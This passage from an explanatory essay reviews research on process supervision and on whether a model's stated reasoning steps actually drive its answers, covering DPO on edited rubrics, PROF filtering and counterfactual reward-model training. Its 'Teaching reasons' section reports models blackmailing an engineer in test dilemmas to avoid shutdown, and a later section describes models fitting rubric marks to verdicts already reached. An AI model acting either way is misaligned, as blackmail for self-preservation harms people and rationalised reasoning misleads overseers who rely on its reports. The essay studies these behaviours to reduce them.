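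This argument applies only if trainers judge each step without regard to the outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's action is correct, so trainers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. A process reward model trained on such estimates spreads the outcome reward over the steps and restores the incentive that judging actions was supposed to remove.

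### Teaching a model reasons

Training on reasons can also change what a model does even if it doesn't state or use those reasons when it answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the adjusted weights affect every later response.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with several kinds of training on older Claude models. The experiments followed a study in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples that closely resembled these test dilemmas improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. Training on examples in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma cut the model's misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test put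 the model itself in the dilemma.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and training on the same responses with ethical deliberation included lowered it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* adds that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so in this test.

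Adding written deliberation to the training data improved the model's behaviour by another 12 percentage points. This is the best argument for rewarding good reasoning even when nobody can show that it drives a particular answer. The improvement could have happened in at least two ways. The model may have learned to deliberate before acting, so that its later choices depend on the text it writes, or it may have acquired different inclinations and would behave better even without deliberating. Testing the trained model with its reasoning removed, or replaced by an argument for blackmail, would help distinguish these explanations. A comparison with deliberation of the same length about something irrelevant would also help show whether the content of the reasons contributed to the improvement.

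It is less clear how far such lessons generalize. The examples that resembled the test did not help on separate audits. One kind of example transferred well to one family of dilemmas, but that is weak support for a general rule. As with debiasing courses for people, a perfect score on a familiar test is weaker evidence than good behaviour in a situation the trainers did not anticipate.

### Letting a program make the decision

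A more direct remedy is to take the last step away from the model. Somov and colleagues had models fill in a rubric, checklist or query and pass it to a program, which then computed the decision. With the program in place, the gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness (matching an edited structure as well as the model's own) fell below 0.03 for most combinations of eight models and four tasks. On the fact-checking task, Qwen3-8B's gap fell from 0.63 to almost nothing. (That starting point is puzzling, because the paper's main results give 0.41 for the same model and task.)

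On the chemistry rubric, gaps remained for two small models, Gemma-2-2B (0.26) and Falcon-3-3B (0.18), apparently because they could not reliably copy the rubric into the format the program required.

Somov's team concludes from the improvement that the gap generally reflects difficulty in applying the rule, such as adding up a rubric correctly. For the program-tracing task, it concludes that the larger models had been ignoring the trace and working out the answer from the code. Either explanation could be right, but the experiment can't distinguish them, because the outside program both does the calculation for the model and prevents it from answering directly.

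It hardly matters to a practical user which is right. If a teacher changes one item in the rubric and a program adds up the total, the grade will change too. The decision depends on the structure by construction, as long as the model passes the structure on accurately. This works only where a fixed rule connects the structure to the decision. A program can't turn five considerations for and against a job candidate into the right choice until someone has decided how to weigh them.

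### Rewarding a model for following edits

Somov and colleagues also tried to change the model itself with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Each prompt contained an edited structure. The better response followed the edit, and the worse one kept the original answer. In the ticket example, the prompt would contain 5 × 8 = 50, and the model would learn to prefer £40 to £30. This training can distinguish Model A from Model B because it rewards what the model does after an intervention.

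The table shows strong faithfulness before and after this training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubric | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking checklist | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Table query | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Program trace | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The abstract's description of the improvement as substantial is fair for Qwen on the chemistry rubric and perhaps for Llama on program traces. But the average gain across all eight comparisons is only about 0.06, and most scores were still below 0.4 after training.

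The usual measures, accuracy and agreement between a model's checklist and its answer, can both improve without the model learning to reason from the checklist. Training Qwen on fact-checking raised its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and the share of answers that agreed with its own checklist from 0.72 to 0.93, but it followed edits to the checklist no better than before. Much like Model B, it had become a better fact-checker whose checklists agreed with its verdicts.

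A model that always follows its written steps will also follow wrong ones, so even complete success would have a drawback. Accuracy barely fell in these experiments (the only drop was from 0.72 to 0.71, for Llama on fact-checking), but the researchers measured it on ordinary problems, not on structures containing accidental mistakes. Trainers have to decide when a model should follow an edit and when it should correct the edit as an error, and the model may not be able to tell which applies from the text alone.

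### Rewarding agreement between steps and answer

Outcome supervision sometimes rewards a right answer reached through bad reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of them counterfeit. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would be unequal even if all four were genuine, so its conclusions were worthless. It still gave the correct minimum of two weighings. According to Claude, which the researchers used as a judge, 26% of a base model's correct solutions contained a flaw.

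The PROF method samples more solutions than it needs and discards those whose step scores disagree with the result. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores, and either a random selection of the incorrect ones or those with the lowest average scores. The model then trains on the remaining solutions using only the outcome reward, so there is less pressure to optimize for the process reward model's scores.

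A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.7% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for ordinary outcome supervision and 47.3% for a reward that blended the step scores with the outcome. Of its correct test answers, 6% had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for outcome supervision. The share was 26% before training, so most of the drop seems to have come from learning to get answers right, although the 26% was measured on different problems.

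The filter is also only somewhat better than chance at removing flawed solutions. When it dropped the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, it removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%.

PROF is meant to increase the share of training data made up of solutions with approved steps and correct answers. Models A and B would both pass the filter, because agreement between the step scores and the answer scores doesn't show that the steps produced the answers.

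### Training the judge on planted errors

Another approach is to improve the judge. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical steps that a theorem prover has verified. They corrupt one step and have the prover derive the later steps as if the false one were true. For most types of error, the prover also confirms that the false step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A language model then turns both chains into ordinary prose. The two arguments are identical up to a known point, where one makes an error and then reasons sensibly from it.

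Human annotators rarely provide such clean examples, and neither does labeling steps by how many continuations reach the right answer. Process reward models trained on these clean examples chose better among eight candidate solutions to logic problems. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The best alternatives trained on other data scored 0.575 and 0.610, respectively, so the advantage over other training data is small, particularly for Qwen.

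The data also provide a hard test for models that judge reasoning. On 100 constructed arguments, Gemini 3.1 classified 94% of steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of arguments, while GPT-4o found it in only 16%. Strong judges can evidently detect unsupported steps in explicit logic. Du's judges were weaker models working on different problems, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the contrast fits the idea that a step's correctness is easier to judge from the text than its importance.

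Approval from a judge like this guarantees at most that the text is a valid argument. The word "counterfactual" describes the training examples, and nobody checks what the model that wrote the argument would have answered if one of its steps had been different.

### Where the steps came from

A model can choose its steps to suit a decision it has already made, even when the decision follows perfectly from those steps. For example, a model might grade chemistry answers with an eight-item rubric and an outside program that adds up the marks. If the model had the impression that an answer deserved a 6, it could mark six items true, and the program would return 6. The grade would still change if a teacher edited an item, so every test of the link between rubric and grade would succeed, even though the model chose the marks to fit its impression.

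Process supervision is well suited to checking each item against the student's answer, which would catch clear mistakes. It would help less with borderline items, where either mark is defensible and a general impression can tip several the same way. In the poker study, most of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors in estimating its chances of winning made caution look justified. A judge assessing one estimate at a time might have accepted many of these errors.

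To test how a model fills in its rubric, a researcher has to edit the question instead of the steps. Deleting the sentence about electron shells from the student's answer should make the corresponding rubric item false and leave the others unchanged. Changing only the student's name should have no effect. A trainer could reward both results to strengthen the link between the evidence and the steps, much as DPO on edited structures is used to strengthen the link between the steps and the answer.

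A trainer could apply the same approach to the fjord question by asking it with a high anchor and with a low one, then rewarding the model when its estimates are both accurate and close together, instead of rewarding it for writing a paragraph of objections to 2,500. That would train the result that the strategy is supposed to produce, whatever reasoning the model writes. It would not show that considering the opposite produced that result, and it would cover only the influences that the trainer thought to vary.
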